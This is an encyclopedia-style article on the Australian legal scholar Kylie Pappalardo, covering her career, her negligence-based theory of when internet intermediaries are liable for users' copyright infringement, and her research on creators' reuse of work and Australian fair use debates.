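# Kylie Pappalardo: Australian scholar of copyright and technology law

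## Education, academic posts and teaching

Kylie Pappalardo is an Australian scholar of copyright and technology law and an Associate Professor in the School of Law at the Queensland University of Technology (QUT) in Brisbane. Her main theoretical work is on when internet companies should be legally liable for copyright infringement by their users. She also studies how copyright affects both artists who reuse existing material and the public's access to culture.

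### Copyright and who answers for infringing it

Copyright gives its owner the exclusive right to copy a creative work, publish it, perform it, adapt it or communicate it to the public. For most works, the right lasts until 70 years after the creator's death. In Australia, copyright covers software, datasets and academic theses as well as books, photographs, films and sound recordings, as Fitzgerald, Fitzgerald and colleagues explain in *Creating a Legal Framework for Copyright Management of Open Access*. Anyone who does any of these things with all or a substantial part of a work, without permission or a legal exception, infringes copyright. Lawyers call this primary infringement when they need to distinguish it from the responsibility of someone else who was involved.

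That someone else is often an online intermediary, a company whose service carries, hosts, finds or enables what other people do on the internet. Internet providers and video platforms are the obvious examples, but Pappalardo (2016), in *A Tort Law Framework for Copyright Authorisation*, also includes file-sharing services and payment processors. If a person uploads a film to a video platform without permission, the uploader is the primary infringer. In Australia, the platform is also liable if it "authorised" the upload, because the Copyright Act 1968 treats authorising an infringement as itself an infringement. Courts have defined the word as "sanction, approve, countenance". They must also consider the defendant's power to prevent the infringement, its relationship with the infringer, and the reasonable steps it might have taken.

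This rule is called authorisation liability, and it applies well beyond internet companies. Fitzgerald and colleagues give the example of a university that lets doctoral students put their theses online, knowing that the students lack permission to use the pictures in them.

Under Australia's fair dealing rules, a person may use a work without permission only if the use is fair and is for a purpose listed in the Copyright Act, such as research or study, criticism or review, or reporting the news. Under fair use in the United States, any purpose can qualify if the use is fair. The difference matters most for uses that Parliament did not think to list. An artist who makes a collage from old magazine photographs could argue in an American court that the collage is fair. In Australia, the artist would first have to show that the collage fits a listed purpose.

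### Degrees and the OAK Law project

Pappalardo earned a Bachelor of Laws with first-class honours and a Bachelor of Creative Industries in creative writing at QUT. She later completed a Graduate Diploma in Legal Practice and a Master of Law there.

Her early research was on the Open Access to Knowledge Law Project, known as OAK Law. Brian Fitzgerald, an intellectual property lawyer who headed QUT's law school until January 2007, led the project with money from the federal education department, according to Sydney University Press' *Biographies*. Open access means putting research online for anyone to read and reuse without charge. In the mid-2000s this was already technically easy, but it was harder legally because the copyright in an article could belong to a publisher or to several people at once. Much of the research was also publicly funded, which Fitzgerald and colleagues saw as a reason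 to let the public read the results.

OAK Law set out to write copyright management rules for research repositories, the online archives where universities keep their staff's papers. In September 2006 the project received $455,000 to study the agreements academics sign with publishers, as Lawyers Weekly reported in *Opening paths to knowledge at QUT* (2006).

Pappalardo's role in this work grew over a few years. In its foreword to a volume of 2005 conference papers, Sydney University Press thanks her for helping with the editing, and Fitzgerald and colleagues thank her for helping with the project's first report. In 2007 she and Anne Fitzgerald, a QUT law professor, published a report on the law of sharing research data. That year she received the Vice-Chancellor's Award for Excellence in Research for her OAK Law work, an honour listed in an older QUT staff profile.

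In 2008 Pappalardo was first author, with Fitzgerald and colleagues, of *Understanding open access in the academic environment*, a 145-page handbook for academics with no legal training who wanted more people to be able to read their work. The handbook describes two ways to do this, publishing in an open access journal or depositing a paper in a repository, and explains how to negotiate with a commercial publisher over who keeps which rights. A "Copyright Toolkit" accompanies the advice. The handbook carries a Creative Commons licence, a free standard licence by which copyright owners let others reuse their work on stated conditions.

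Pappalardo was a senior researcher with Creative Commons Australia, worked with the Arts Law Centre of Queensland and sat on the board of Youth Arts Queensland, according to her contributor page at the academic journal *Internet Policy Review*.

### Georgetown and the doctorate

In 2010 and 2011 Pappalardo studied for a second master's degree in law at Georgetown University in Washington, D.C. She graduated with distinction and an average of 3.97 out of 4, and won the Thomas B Chetwood SJ Prize for the best grades in the general master's programme.

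Pappalardo wrote her doctoral thesis, dated June 2016, at Australian Catholic University. Brian Fitzgerald supervised it with John Gilchrist and the American legal scholar Julie Cohen, and an Australian Postgraduate Award from the federal government funded the research. In the thesis, Pappalardo examines how far authorisation liability should reach on the internet. She bases her answer on negligence, the part of tort law that makes people liable for harm they cause by breaching a duty to take reasonable care. She returned to the subject in a 2023 book, *A New Framework for Intermediary Liability*.

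### Posts at QUT and ADM+S

Pappalardo began teaching law at QUT before she finished her doctorate. She then combined a lectureship with a postdoctoral fellowship on intellectual property and 3D printing, according to her biography on WILMap, Stanford Law School's online map of intermediary liability law. Matthew Rimmer led the project, which compared Australian law with that of Canada, the United States, the United Kingdom, Switzerland and the European Union. A 3D printer turns a digital file into a physical object, so a single print can raise questions under copyright, designs, trade mark and patent law. According to Research Data Australia's *Inventing the Future*, the project was to examine how the technology would disrupt each of these areas of law and to advise industry and government. As a lecturer, Pappalardo also led QUT's research programme on copyright law and creative communities.

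From 2021 to 2024, Pappalardo held a Discovery Early Career Researcher Award from the Australian Research Council for a project on copyright and public access to film and television. She was promoted to Associate Professor around the end of that period. QUT's staff profile *Dr Kylie Pappalardo*, copied in April 2024, lists her as a Senior Lecturer, while ADM+S's *Annual Report 2025* and QUT's current profile, *Kylie Pappalardo*, list her as an Associate Professor. The current profile also lists her as a Chief Investigator at the university's Digital Media Research Centre.

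ADM+S, the ARC Centre of Excellence for Automated Decision-Making and Society, is a research network across eight Australian universities, including QUT. Its lawyers, computer scientists and media researchers study how automated systems affect people and how society should govern them. The centre began in 2020 and has funding until 2027, according to UNSW's *Automated Decision Making and Society*.

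Pappalardo is one of 42 Associate Investigators at ADM+S, who "lead and contribute to the Centre's Research Programs and Focus Areas" (ADM+S, *Associate Investigators*). The programmes cover people, data, machines and institutions, and the focus areas are health, social services, mobilities, and news and media. The centre also has 22 Chief Investigators. Pappalardo's academic post remains at QUT.

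According to QUT, Pappalardo has been on the board of the Australian Digital Alliance, which represents copyright users, since 2020. In April 2024 she joined the steering committee of the federal government's Copyright and Artificial Intelligence Reference Group, as Nickels (2024) announced in *Dr Kylie Pappalardo joins the Federal Government's new copyright and AI reference*.

### Teaching and supervision

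QUT gave Pappalardo a Vice-Chancellor's Performance Award for Excellence in Teaching in 2015. In 2017 she became a Fellow of the Higher Education Academy, a British body that recognises university teachers who meet a professional standard. The fellowship is a teaching credential, not a research one, although one QUT profile lists it under learned academies.

The best-documented part of her teaching work is "I Belong in the LLB" (Bachelor of Laws), a well-being programme for law students. *The 'I belong in the LLB' program* (Duffy, Field and colleagues, including Pappalardo, 2016) sets out the reasons for it. Students arrive at law school in much the same state of mind as other people aged 18 to 34, but surveys had found about 35 per cent of law students in high distress. Although nobody knew exactly what caused the decline, the QUT group thought that law schools had a duty to act and that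 students had to take some responsibility for their own mental health.

The programme included wellness days, help with exam preparation from the law library, links to the careers and counselling services, and a buddy scheme run with the student law society. Staff also added well-being to two compulsory subjects, first-year dispute resolution and third-year ethics. The group drew on positive psychology, which studies what helps people do well as much as what makes them ill. They reasoned that a programme about illness alone would offer little to the 65 per cent of students who were not in high distress.

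The programme's website opened with an animated film in which two students sit at a lopsided desk in the QUT law library, worrying about assessments and jobs, until a lecturer arrives with a toolbox and the tools climb out and steady the desk. One of the tools is a spirit level, which represents balance. Duffy and colleagues explain that they avoided dark clouds and the black dog that the World Health Organization had used in a film about depression, because they feared such images would put law students off. In 2016 the group had no evidence that the programme or the film improved anybody's mental health, but it planned to test the programme and students' responses to the film later.

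QUT also lists Pappalardo as a supervisor of six current doctoral projects. She is principal supervisor of one, on streaming platforms and cultural exclusion under copyright, and associate supervisor of the other five, whose subjects range from patents on medical diagnostics to the regulation of cell-cultivated meat. Two of the projects concern AI. One develops a legal framework for "representational harms" from generative AI, which arise from how a system portrays or leaves out groups of people. The other investigates the production of AI-generated content in China's platform economy. The arguments in these projects belong to the students and are poor evidence of Pappalardo's own opinions.

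The completed theses Pappalardo has supervised include studies of copyright in Myanmar (2021), open publishing (2022), voter privacy (2023), recommendation algorithms on cultural platforms (2024) and the legal management of media content about Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people (2026).

### Collaborators

The doctoral thesis and the 2023 book are Pappalardo's alone. Much of the rest is joint work, and a handful of names recur.

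Brian Fitzgerald is the earliest of them. Besides the open access handbook, he and Pappalardo wrote a chapter on copyright, fair use and the Australian Constitution, published in 2015 in a collection he edited with Gilchrist.

Nicolas Suzor, a professor at QUT and a Chief Investigator at ADM+S, has written with her for longer and on more subjects. In a 2011 article, they considered whether Australian competition law could apply to "patent ambush", in which a company helps to set a technical standard without disclosing a patent that the standard will infringe. They wrote about intermediaries in a 2016 chapter with R. Choi and a 2018 article in the *Sydney Law Review*.

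Patricia Aufderheide, an American communication scholar, worked with Pappalardo, Suzor and J. Stevens on *Imagination Foregone* (2017), a study of how Australian creators reuse other people's material. The four also wrote a 2018 article on how narrow copyright exceptions disadvantage those creators. Aufderheide and Pappalardo wrote another article in 2020, on creators' beliefs about authorship.

Pappalardo wrote the 2019 paper *In Support of Tolerated Use* with James Meese of RMIT University in Melbourne, also a Chief Investigator at ADM+S. It is a thought experiment about what would follow if copyright law took more notice of the social norms that already guide how people share and reuse work.

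Pappalardo returned to the problem she had worked on in her OAK Law years, this time with Kathy Bowrey of UNSW Sydney. Bowrey led an ARC project on how universities produce, manage and own knowledge, and the UNSW Allens Hub page *Professor Kathy Bowrey* lists Pappalardo as a team member. In 2024 the group published an article in the *Federal Law Review* on how to manage copyright ownership in research publications so that the public benefits more from the research.

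## When an internet company should answer for its users' infringement

Pappalardo argues that Australian authorisation law does not distinguish a company that helped to bring about its users' infringement from one that merely could have done something about it. She sees this problem in both the dictionary synonyms that courts use to define "authorise" and the three factors in the Copyright Act. For her own theory of liability, she looks for the distinction in the law of negligence.

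### From a library photocopier to iiNet

The leading early case, *UNSW v Moorhouse* (1975), concerned photocopying at the University of New South Wales. The Australian Copyright Council arranged for a graduate to copy part of Frank Moorhouse's book *The Americans, Baby* in the university's library, then brought a test case against the university. The High Court found the university liable because it had supplied both the books and the machines, hardly supervised their use, and put up notices that described the wrong copyright exception.

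Justice Gibbs reasoned that people authorise infringement if they control the means of committing it, let others use those means while suspecting that infringement is likely, and take no reasonable steps to keep the use lawful. In 2000 Parliament turned this reasoning into the three statutory factors, which are in section 36(1A) of the Act for works such as books and music, and in section 101(1A) for films, recordings and broadcasts.

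One of the factors is the defendant's power to prevent the infringement, which courts have interpreted broadly. A man named Cooper ran MP3s4FREE, a website where users could post links to infringing music files. Justice Branson accepted that Cooper could not stop people adding or following links while the site was running, but held that he had the power to prevent infringement because he could have chosen not to run it. By that reasoning, any company has the power to prevent anything its users do. In a 2005 case about the file-sharing program Kazaa, the court found that the distributor, Sharman, had the power because it could have added a keyword filter, even though Kazaa had no central server from which to control its users. Pappalardo thinks the court conflated two of the factors by identifying a reasonable step and then treating the ability to take it as control.

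The High Court took a narrower view in *Roadshow Films v iiNet* (2012). Film studios sued iiNet, then Australia's third-largest internet provider, because its customers were sharing films over BitTorrent, a system in which users download pieces of a file from one another. For about a year, a group representing the studios had sent iiNet notices of alleged infringements, up to 350 a day. iiNet did not respond by warning customers or closing their accounts.

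All five judges ruled for iiNet. It could not control BitTorrent or remove the films. It could only close accounts, which would also have cut customers off from lawful uses of the internet, and those customers could have switched to another provider. The notices also failed to explain properly how the studios had gathered their evidence.

Pappalardo agrees with the result but thinks it left the law unclear. The judges called iiNet's power "indirect" without saying how direct a power must be. They also did not resolve the conflict between two lines of cases on indifference. In 1924 an English court excused a theatre company's managing director who wrote that he did not care what the orchestra played. In 1990 an Australian court found the head of a tavern company liable for ignoring what bands played there. She finds no change in the law between those dates that explains the difference.

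In July 2014 the Australian government proposed that the list of factors no longer include the power to prevent infringement. Under the proposal, which stalled, an internet provider might have had to act against infringement that it had no real power to stop.

### Why the ability to help is not a duty to help

Copyright owners argue that internet providers should act against infringement because they know it is happening and can do something about it. Pappalardo calls this "capacity masquerading as responsibility". In negligence law, a passerby who sees a stranger drowning in a lake has no duty to throw in a life raft, however easy it would be, but someone who pushed the stranger in does.

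Lawyers call the passer-by's failure to help nonfeasance, because it leaves the victim no worse off. Misfeasance is conduct that helps to create the danger, and it can include omissions, such as a driver's failure to brake before hitting a cyclist.

The common law usually imposes no liability for nonfeasance, or failing to act. This is partly out of respect for individual freedom and partly because liability is supposed to deter unreasonable behaviour, and a person who did nothing to cause the harm has not behaved in a way that needs deterring. The common law makes exceptions for people who helped to create the risk and people who control the wrongdoer. Pappalardo builds her framework on these two exceptions.

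### Step one: did the company contribute to the risk?

Every harm has many preconditions. If someone drops a lit cigarette on dry leaves and starts a bushfire, the fire depended on the leaves and oxygen as well as the cigarette. Online infringement likewise depends on electricity, cables and an internet connection. If supplying something necessary for the infringement were enough to make someone liable, everyone who supplied any of these would be liable.

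Pappalardo narrows the possible causes with the abnormal conditions test from *Causation in the Law*, by the legal philosophers H.L.A. Hart and Tony Honoré. Under this test, the cause is whatever made the difference between the normal course of events and the harmful one. Leaves and oxygen are also present on days without fires, so the cigarette is the cause of the fire.

Their natural consequences test applies when the defendant gave someone else an opportunity to do harm. Under the test, the defendant contributed to the harm if it was of a kind likely to result from that opportunity. For example, a friend who leaves your house unlocked has contributed to the burglary that follows, but a householder who stores firewood in the cellar has not contributed to a fire that a pyromaniac starts with it.

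Under this test the harm must be likely, not just foreseeable. In *Smith v Littlewoods* (1987), young people broke into an empty cinema in Britain and started a fire that burned down neighbouring buildings. The cinema's owners were not liable. Lord Mackay thought a break-in was probable but a fire was only possible.

Pappalardo applies the natural consequences test to copyright, asking whether infringement is a natural consequence of the opportunity that a service gives its users. If it is, the company must take reasonable precautions, and it is liable only if it fails to take them. She rejects the abnormal conditions test because new copying technology is always abnormal at first, and the test would burden its makers for that reason alone.

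The tort scholars Jane Stapleton and Richard Wright object to this approach to causation. They want courts to establish the facts first and then decide openly who should be responsible, rather than treat the second decision as a question of causation. Stapleton gives the example of Lee Harvey Oswald's great-great-grandmother. If she had decided not to have children, President Kennedy would not have been shot. Nobody calls her decision a cause of his death, but Stapleton regards that as a judgment about responsibility.

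Pappalardo adopts David Hamer's reply that the decision explains why Oswald existed but not why he fired. She adds that whether to impose a duty is itself a question of responsibility, so a test that includes judgments about responsibility is suitable. This answer is fair, provided that judges explain why they think infringement was likely.

### Step two: did the company control the infringers?

A company that did not contribute to the risk may still have a duty if it has actual control over the infringers and their actions. Controlling the place where the wrong happens is not enough. Negligence law recognises few relationships with this kind of control, mainly those between parents and children, schools and pupils, and prisons and prisoners.

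Pappalardo worked out this part of her theory first, in *Duty and Control in Intermediary Copyright Liability* (2014), written after the iiNet decision. She distinguished the ability to control people from the ability to hinder them. An internet provider can hinder a customer who shares films if it closes the account, but it cannot control what the customer does with BitTorrent. In her theory, only control can create a duty, though small measures may be enough to meet that duty once it exists.

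### Step three: did the company take reasonable care?

A company with a duty is at fault only if it does less than a reasonable company in its position would have done. Most Australian states and territories have similar statutes on how to decide this, and Pappalardo applies their four main factors to copyright:

- **Probability of harm:** how much of the service's use is likely to infringe copyright.
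- **Seriousness of harm:** how widely the copies spread and how much the copyright owner is likely to lose. Courts should ask for evidence of this, because not every unlicensed download replaces a sale.
- **Burden of precautions:** how expensive, difficult and inconvenient they would be.
- **Social utility:** what the public gains from the service and would lose if the company restricted it.

She uses social utility to account for users' interests. Users are not parties to these lawsuits, even though copyright owners often want courts to make companies disconnect them or block their files. She lists six interests that courts should consider: choosing when and how to enjoy a work, self-expression, personal connection with a work, community, education and play. A precaution that seriously interferes with these interests may not be reasonable.

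The "reasonable company" here is usually an educated layperson, not a copyright lawyer, so it does not have to work out for itself whether each use is a fair dealing. A clear and well-supported notice from a copyright owner raises the standard of care, and a vague one lowers it. The copyright owner must also say which precaution the company should have taken and show that it was reasonable, though sometimes the reasonable response is to do nothing.

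### Step four: did the breach cause harm?

Finally, the copyright owner must show that the company's lack of care caused the harm. In the thesis, Pappalardo assumes that infringement is itself a harm, but admits there is too little evidence on whether unlicensed copying costs owners money. The 2023 book has a separate chapter on the problem. Xiao (2024), reviewing the book in *The intricate interplay between copyright law and technology*, reports that Pappalardo wants owners to identify and prove the harm the company caused, and courts to keep damages proportionate. Xiao also notes that Pappalardo regards the idea of copyright harm as unfinished.

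### An internet provider and a file-sharing service

An internet provider such as iiNet has no duty under this framework. Pappalardo argues that infringement is foreseeable but is not a natural consequence of going online, because people normally expect to use an internet connection for everyday purposes such as banking, study and messages. This is her reply to a claim by the American recording industry's trade body that piracy uses 24 per cent of the world's internet bandwidth. The provider also does not control its customers, so its indifference to their infringement does not matter legally. She puts payment companies such as Visa and PayPal in the same position.

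An internet provider could still take on a duty voluntarily. For example, it might join an industry code and promise to send warnings to its customers. If copyright owners reasonably relied on that promise and the provider stopped sending warnings without telling them, it might be liable for the resulting infringement. Pappalardo worries that the damages could be far too high for what may be only a failure to send a letter.

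The distributor of a file-sharing program such as Kazaa, by contrast, has a duty. Courts have repeatedly found that people use such programs overwhelmingly to infringe copyright, so infringement is a natural consequence of distributing them. A court would then weigh the scale of the infringement against the burden of precautions and the program's value to users, some of whom share files lawfully.

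The Australian court treated the possibility of a keyword filter as evidence that Sharman could control infringement. Under Pappalardo's framework, Sharman's duty comes from its part in creating the risk, and the court considers the filter only afterwards, when it asks whether a reasonable distributor would have used it. If infringement had not been a likely result of the program, the availability of a filter would not have created a duty.

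### Video platforms and automated filtering

Some services are harder to classify. Sony's Betamax video recorder let people record television at home. A survey found that 96 per cent of owners had used it to record programmes to watch later, which the US Supreme Court held in 1984 was fair use. Pappalardo would still give Sony a duty. She argues that copying a broadcast infringes copyright unless a licence or an exception applies, whereas ordinary internet use does not infringe.

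This is a weak point in the theory. The natural consequences test is about what is likely, and most people used both Betamax and the internet lawfully, but Pappalardo separates the two by the kind of act they make possible. The distinction might make little difference to Sony, since a court could decide that no further precautions were reasonable. But Sony would still have to defend its conduct at a stage that an internet provider never reaches.

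She also thinks YouTube has a duty, because unlicensed uploads are a probable result of how it works. She is less sure about sites such as Facebook, where people mostly share their own news. In doubtful cases, she would assume the company contributed to the risk and let the court decide whether it took reasonable care. The causation test therefore clears internet providers early but leaves most of the argument about platforms to the question of reasonable care.

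As a precaution, a platform could use an automated filter to block uploads that appear to contain protected works. A filter can check far more material than staff could, but it may also block a film clip that fair dealing allows in a review. Pappalardo gives repeated copying of entire works as an example of infringement clear enough to require a response. On that reasoning, a filter for whole films would be easier to justify than one that also blocked short clips.

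In *The Liability of Australian Online Intermediaries*, Pappalardo and Suzor (2018) also worry that companies have to judge the legality of millions of items, often without the ability to make difficult legal judgments, and that their decisions lack the safeguards of a court. But Pappalardo and Suzor accept that giving companies some responsibility seems to be the only realistic way to enforce the law online.

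### From copyright to other kinds of liability

The 2018 article extends the argument to defamation, racial vilification, misleading conduct and contempt of court. Pappalardo and Suzor find that courts in these areas, as in copyright, mainly use intention, passivity and knowledge to limit the liability of internet companies. They think all three work badly. In some cases, courts have inferred that a company adopted a post merely because it knew about the post. A company that moderates posts can also face more legal risk than one that leaves them alone, because moderation makes it look like a publisher.

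In her thesis, Pappalardo argues against basing copyright liability on intention, because the law is mostly concerned with results. A person who tries to infringe but fails is not liable. She sees no reason to treat intermediaries differently, since a company's intentions do not change whether its service contributes to infringement.

The 2018 article's proposal goes less far than its criticism. Pappalardo and Suzor suspect that principles from negligence could guide the other areas of law without major changes, but they leave that work for later. In the 2023 book, *A New Framework for Intermediary Liability* returns to copyright and keeps the thesis's two routes to a duty, causation and control.

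### The cheapest cost avoider

The main rival to this theory comes from economics. Infringers are numerous, often anonymous and sometimes overseas, and many have little money. Suing them one by one is, in the American law professor Randal Picker's phrase, "a teaspoon solution to an ocean problem". An internet company may be able to prevent infringement more cheaply than anyone else, which would make it the "cheapest cost avoider". On this view, the law should make it act whether or not it did anything wrong.

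Pappalardo replies that this confuses efficiency with fault. It also tends to overlook the effect on users. Closing an account may cost an internet provider little, but it can deprive a household of banking, study and everything else it does online. She considers cost when deciding what a responsible company should have done, but she does not think low cost can make a company responsible in the first place.

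This is a good argument against making internet providers pay damages, but it does not show that they should never have to help stop infringement. Since 2015, Australian courts have been able to order providers to block infringing websites without finding the providers liable. A supporter of the economic argument could accept Pappalardo's view of liability and still favour such orders. She leaves these orders out of the theory, which concerns only when a company is legally responsible for what its users do.

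### Xiao's objections

Xiao, a doctoral researcher in law at the University of Szeged in Hungary, praises the book's structure and use of established legal principles, but finds the "real and actual control" test highly abstract and possibly hard for judges to apply. Pappalardo's answer, in her thesis, is that the test is narrower than "power to prevent" and can draw on negligence cases about parents, schools and prisons. Xiao also reports Pappalardo's view that internet companies outside the first exception will rarely have enough control to be liable. The test should therefore be easy to apply to ordinary internet providers. It is less clear how judges should apply it to a company that closely supervises its users, because that relationship doesn't obviously resemble a parent's with a child or a prison's with an inmate.

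Xiao's second objection is that flexible standards may be costly to apply and make decisions less predictable. Pappalardo anticipates this in her thesis, citing research by Barton Beebe, Pamela Samuelson and Matthew Sag that found consistent patterns in American fair use decisions, despite the doctrine's reputation for uncertainty. She also cites a 2002 paper by John Braithwaite, who studied the regulation of finance, tax and nursing homes. He concluded that detailed rules give more certainty in simple, stable settings, but that broad principles, or a mixture of the two, can do better where conditions change and much money is at stake. Under detailed rules alone, companies can obey the letter of each rule while avoiding its purpose.

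This evidence shows that flexible standards can be predictable, but not that this one would be. Beebe studied decisions from 1978 to 2005, by which time American judges had applied the fair use factors many times. Australian judges have long experience with negligence but little experience weighing a video platform's value to its users against a film studio's losses, so the first few cases would probably be hard to predict.

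The third objection, from Xiao, is that the book lists European Union directives and the law of two member states among the laws it covers, but says little about them. Pappalardo left continental European law out of the thesis to keep the project manageable, and did not claim there that her framework would work in other countries. That explains the gap in the thesis, but Xiao's criticism still applies to the book, which is presented as international.

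### *Cox v Sony*

In March 2026 the US Supreme Court decided a case much like iiNet's. Record companies had sued Cox, an internet provider with about six million subscribers, for continuing to serve customers after repeated notices of infringement. A lower court had found Cox liable for contributory infringement, the nearest American equivalent of authorisation. The Supreme Court reversed the decision, according to a comparison of the two cases by the Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin.

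Justice Thomas, writing for seven of the nine judges, held that a provider is liable only if it intended its service to be used for infringement. A copyright owner can prove this by showing either that the provider encouraged infringement or that the service has no substantial lawful use. Knowing about infringement and failing to stop it is not enough. Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Jackson, agreed that Cox was not liable but thought the majority had narrowed liability too far. She warned that internet providers would now have little legal reason to act against infringement, even when they knew about it.

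Pappalardo's framework would also clear Cox, but she would ask whether infringement was a natural consequence of internet access, not what Cox intended. The difference matters more for a video platform with many lawful uses. The American test makes the platform liable for contributory infringement only if it encourages infringement, while hers requires it to take reasonable precautions whenever unlicensed uploads are likely, even if it never wanted them. Justice Sotomayor's warning also applies to Pappalardo's treatment of internet providers, because they would usually have no duty to act on even a perfect infringement notice.

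Pappalardo argues that indifference matters only when there is a duty to act, and Australian law has moved a little closer to that language. In the 2023 *Campaigntrack* case, about copied real estate software, the High Court held that indifference can amount to authorisation only if the defendant's position and knowledge were enough to create "a duty to take reasonable steps". But the court based the duty partly on what the defendant knew, while she bases it on contribution to the risk or control over the infringer.

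Gilbert + Tobin proposes a less radical solution than Pappalardo's. It would keep "power to prevent" at the centre of the law but require that power to be practical, specific and close to the infringement. This could protect ordinary internet providers without borrowing a causation test from negligence law, while still allowing claims against marketplaces, file hosts and AI services that have more precise control. But it would not explain why a company that can stop infringement should have to do so, which is what Pappalardo wants the causation test to do.

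## Creators' reuse of existing work and public access to culture

Pappalardo's research on creative work starts from the point that many people are both creators, who want copyright protection, and users, who want access to existing work, though people often describe copyright reform as a contest between the two groups. A documentary maker owns the copyright in a finished film but may need permission for a song playing in the background of a scene. Wider copyright exceptions might save the filmmaker money during production but cost them money when other people reuse the film.

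Aufderheide, Pappalardo and colleagues (2018), in *Calculating the consequences of narrow Australian copyright exceptions*, argue that Australian policymakers had heard much about the income creators might lose under wider exceptions but almost nothing about how narrow exceptions harm creators. Unlike many European and Commonwealth countries, Australia has no general right of quotation, and its courts have interpreted the listed fair dealing purposes narrowly. Parliament also has to write a new exception when technology creates a new use. Video recorders went on sale in 1971, but Australians could not lawfully use them to tape television at home until 2006.

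### What creators gave up

For *Imagination foregone* (2017), Pappalardo, Aufderheide, Suzor and Stevens interviewed 29 Australian creators between January and April 2017. They found participants through word of mouth and personal contacts, a method called snowball sampling. The group had 19 men and 10 women, according to Pappalardo and Meese, who used the same interviews in a separate article. The creators ranged from beginners to people with more than 20 years' experience and included filmmakers, authors, composers, DJs, YouTube creators and street artists. All had some experience of reusing other people's work.

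Most of the creators found asking for permission frustrating and confusing. *How copyright law is holding back Australian creators* (Bansal and Pappalardo, 2018) describes a composer who wanted to set a dead poet's work to music for a play. The poet's publisher did not answer for months, so the composer had to write new lyrics with the same rhymes, stresses and meaning as the poem. Permission arrived about a year after the play was staged.

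The other case was a 20-minute documentary about a small choir in rural Australia. It contained less than two minutes of copyrighted music, in clips of a few seconds each, and the licences would have cost more than $10,000. The filmmaker could not raise the money and gave up the project.

Some creators dropped ideas while brainstorming, or avoided music sampling and films about musicians. Filmmakers degraded the sound in pub and restaurant scenes to avoid paying for background music. O'Connell's *Center Research Reaches Australian Policymakers* mentions filmmakers who finished a film because they thought Australia's exceptions for journalism covered it, but they were wrong and could not distribute it.

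Bansal and Pappalardo also found that creators mostly judge reuse by what they have added to the earlier work, while courts look at what they have taken from it. In the "Kookaburra" case of 2010, the band Men at Work lost, despite its own contribution to the song "Down Under", because the song's flute riff copied part of a 1930s folk song.

The team also surveyed professional and amateur creators online and received 476 responses. Aufderheide and colleagues report that 66 per cent had avoided or abandoned a project because of copyright, and 63 per cent had changed one, for example by leaving out a quotation. A quarter had spent more than three months obtaining licences. But 89 per cent said their own copyright was at least somewhat important to them. The researchers did not see these findings as contradictory, and they recommended a system that allows freer reuse, perhaps through fair use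 or a right of quotation.

The 66 per cent figure describes the people who answered, not Australian creators in general. Creative Matters' *Does Australian copyright help academic creators* (2017) reported, while the survey was still open, that almost two-thirds of respondents had avoided or abandoned a project. Creators with a copyright grievance probably had more reason than others to take part. The survey also cannot show how many of the lost projects a wider exception would have saved, since some might not have been fair use either. The interviews are better evidence of how copyright stops projects than of how often it does so.

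The Australian Digital Alliance, which supports fair use, paid for *Imagination foregone*. According to O'Connell, the researchers said they were independent of the Alliance's policy agenda, and the report makes no policy recommendations. Pappalardo joined the Alliance's board three years later.

### The case against fair use

Official inquiries recommended a fair use exception for Australia in 1998, 2014 and 2016, although another committee concluded in 2000 that the costs would probably outweigh the benefits. Rights holders have opposed it throughout.

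Their economic argument is about incentives. In a report on the website of the royalty collector Screenrights, the accounting firm PwC (2017) accepts that some exceptions benefit society. But it expects fair use to weaken professional creators' incentives, because people would stop paying for uses that now need a licence, or at least claim that they could stop.

Rights holders also value the certainty of a closed list. *The operation of fair dealing exceptions in the digital environment*, part of the Australian Law Reform Commission's inquiry, records several who thought the existing exceptions worked well. The publisher John Wiley & Sons called them "well defined and understood", but many of Pappalardo's interviewees did not know what "parody and satire" or "criticism or review" meant when applied to art.

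Many artists also opposed the change. In an open letter from the National Association for the Visual Arts (NAVA), they rejected fair use as "straight out of the Big Tech playbook" and said it would make it harder for Australian artists to earn a living.

Aufderheide and colleagues reply that collecting societies, which sell licences and distribute the fees, supplied many of the arguments that creators' organisations used. The Copyright Agency, one of the largest, treated fair use as if it meant unlimited free use, and many arts groups adopted the slogan "free is not fair". Aufderheide and Davis (2017), in *Contributors and Arguments in Australian Policy Debates on Fair Use and Copyright*, analysed 350 submissions to two government inquiries and found few creators' voices and little about how people create.

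This may explain where the slogans came from, but it does not answer the argument about income. An artist who borrows a collecting society's wording can still be right to fear losing fees. The *Poetics* survey measured what creators pay and give up when they reuse work, but not the fees they could lose when others reuse theirs.

A government-commissioned cost-benefit study by Ernst & Young in 2016 favoured fair use over both the current law and a longer list of fair dealing purposes. Alexander, Bowrey and colleagues (2022), in *Consultation on the Exposure Draft of the Copyright Amendment (Access Reform) Bill*, cite it against a government plan for a limited quotation exception. They add that if owners sell licences for uses that would be free under fair use, "such markets deserve to be disrupted". Pappalardo was not among the eighteen academics who signed the submission.

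### Why remixers defend copyright

Pappalardo and Aufderheide (2020), in *Romantic Remixers*, offer another explanation for creators' resistance to fair use. They reanalysed the Australian survey alongside surveys of 516 documentary filmmakers and 1,200 American visual artists, and compared the answers with those of 1,400 members of the public in seven countries. They looked for signs of the Romantic idea of authorship, in which a work comes from the genius of one person.

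Pappalardo and Aufderheide found these traces even among people who remix for a living. Creators tended to regard sampling as easier or lazier than starting from nothing. They thought being refused permission could make an artist more inventive, and they blamed artists who failed to find a way around a refusal. They saw payment and credit as recognition that artists deserve. Attitudes were much the same in Australia and the United States, despite their different laws. Pappalardo and Aufderheide conclude that large media companies benefit from these beliefs when they campaign for stronger copyright.

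If obstacles sometimes improve a work, as this finding suggests, some of the changes that creators reported in the earlier survey may not have been losses. The belief that artists deserve payment also hardly needs a Romantic explanation, since people in most jobs expect to be paid. An artist may oppose fair use for that reason alone.

### Tolerated use

The article with Meese looks for a remedy that needs neither fair use nor a new Act of Parliament. The argument has five premises:

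1. People constantly infringe copyright in small ways that owners usually ignore, such as sampling a few seconds of a song or reposting a picture. The American legal scholar Tim Wu calls this "tolerated use".
2. If an owner does sue and wins, Australian courts usually presume that the infringement caused irreparable harm and order the defendant to stop. Lawyers call this a property rule, because it treats copying like trespassing on land. Under a liability rule, the defendant would pay for any damage instead.
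3. The presumption is often false. Copying clearly harms the owner when people use the copy in place of the original, but a sample or a documentary clip rarely replaces the song or film it came from.
4. Authors can also suffer harm that is not financial, and Australian law already recognises this through moral rights. An author has a right to be credited and a right of integrity, which protects the work from treatment that damages the author's honour or reputation. Neither right is infringed if the user behaved reasonably.
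5. Courts have discretion over injunctions, so judges could stop presuming harm without any change to the legislation. The US Supreme Court did this for patents in 2006, and American courts have since applied its reasoning to copyright.

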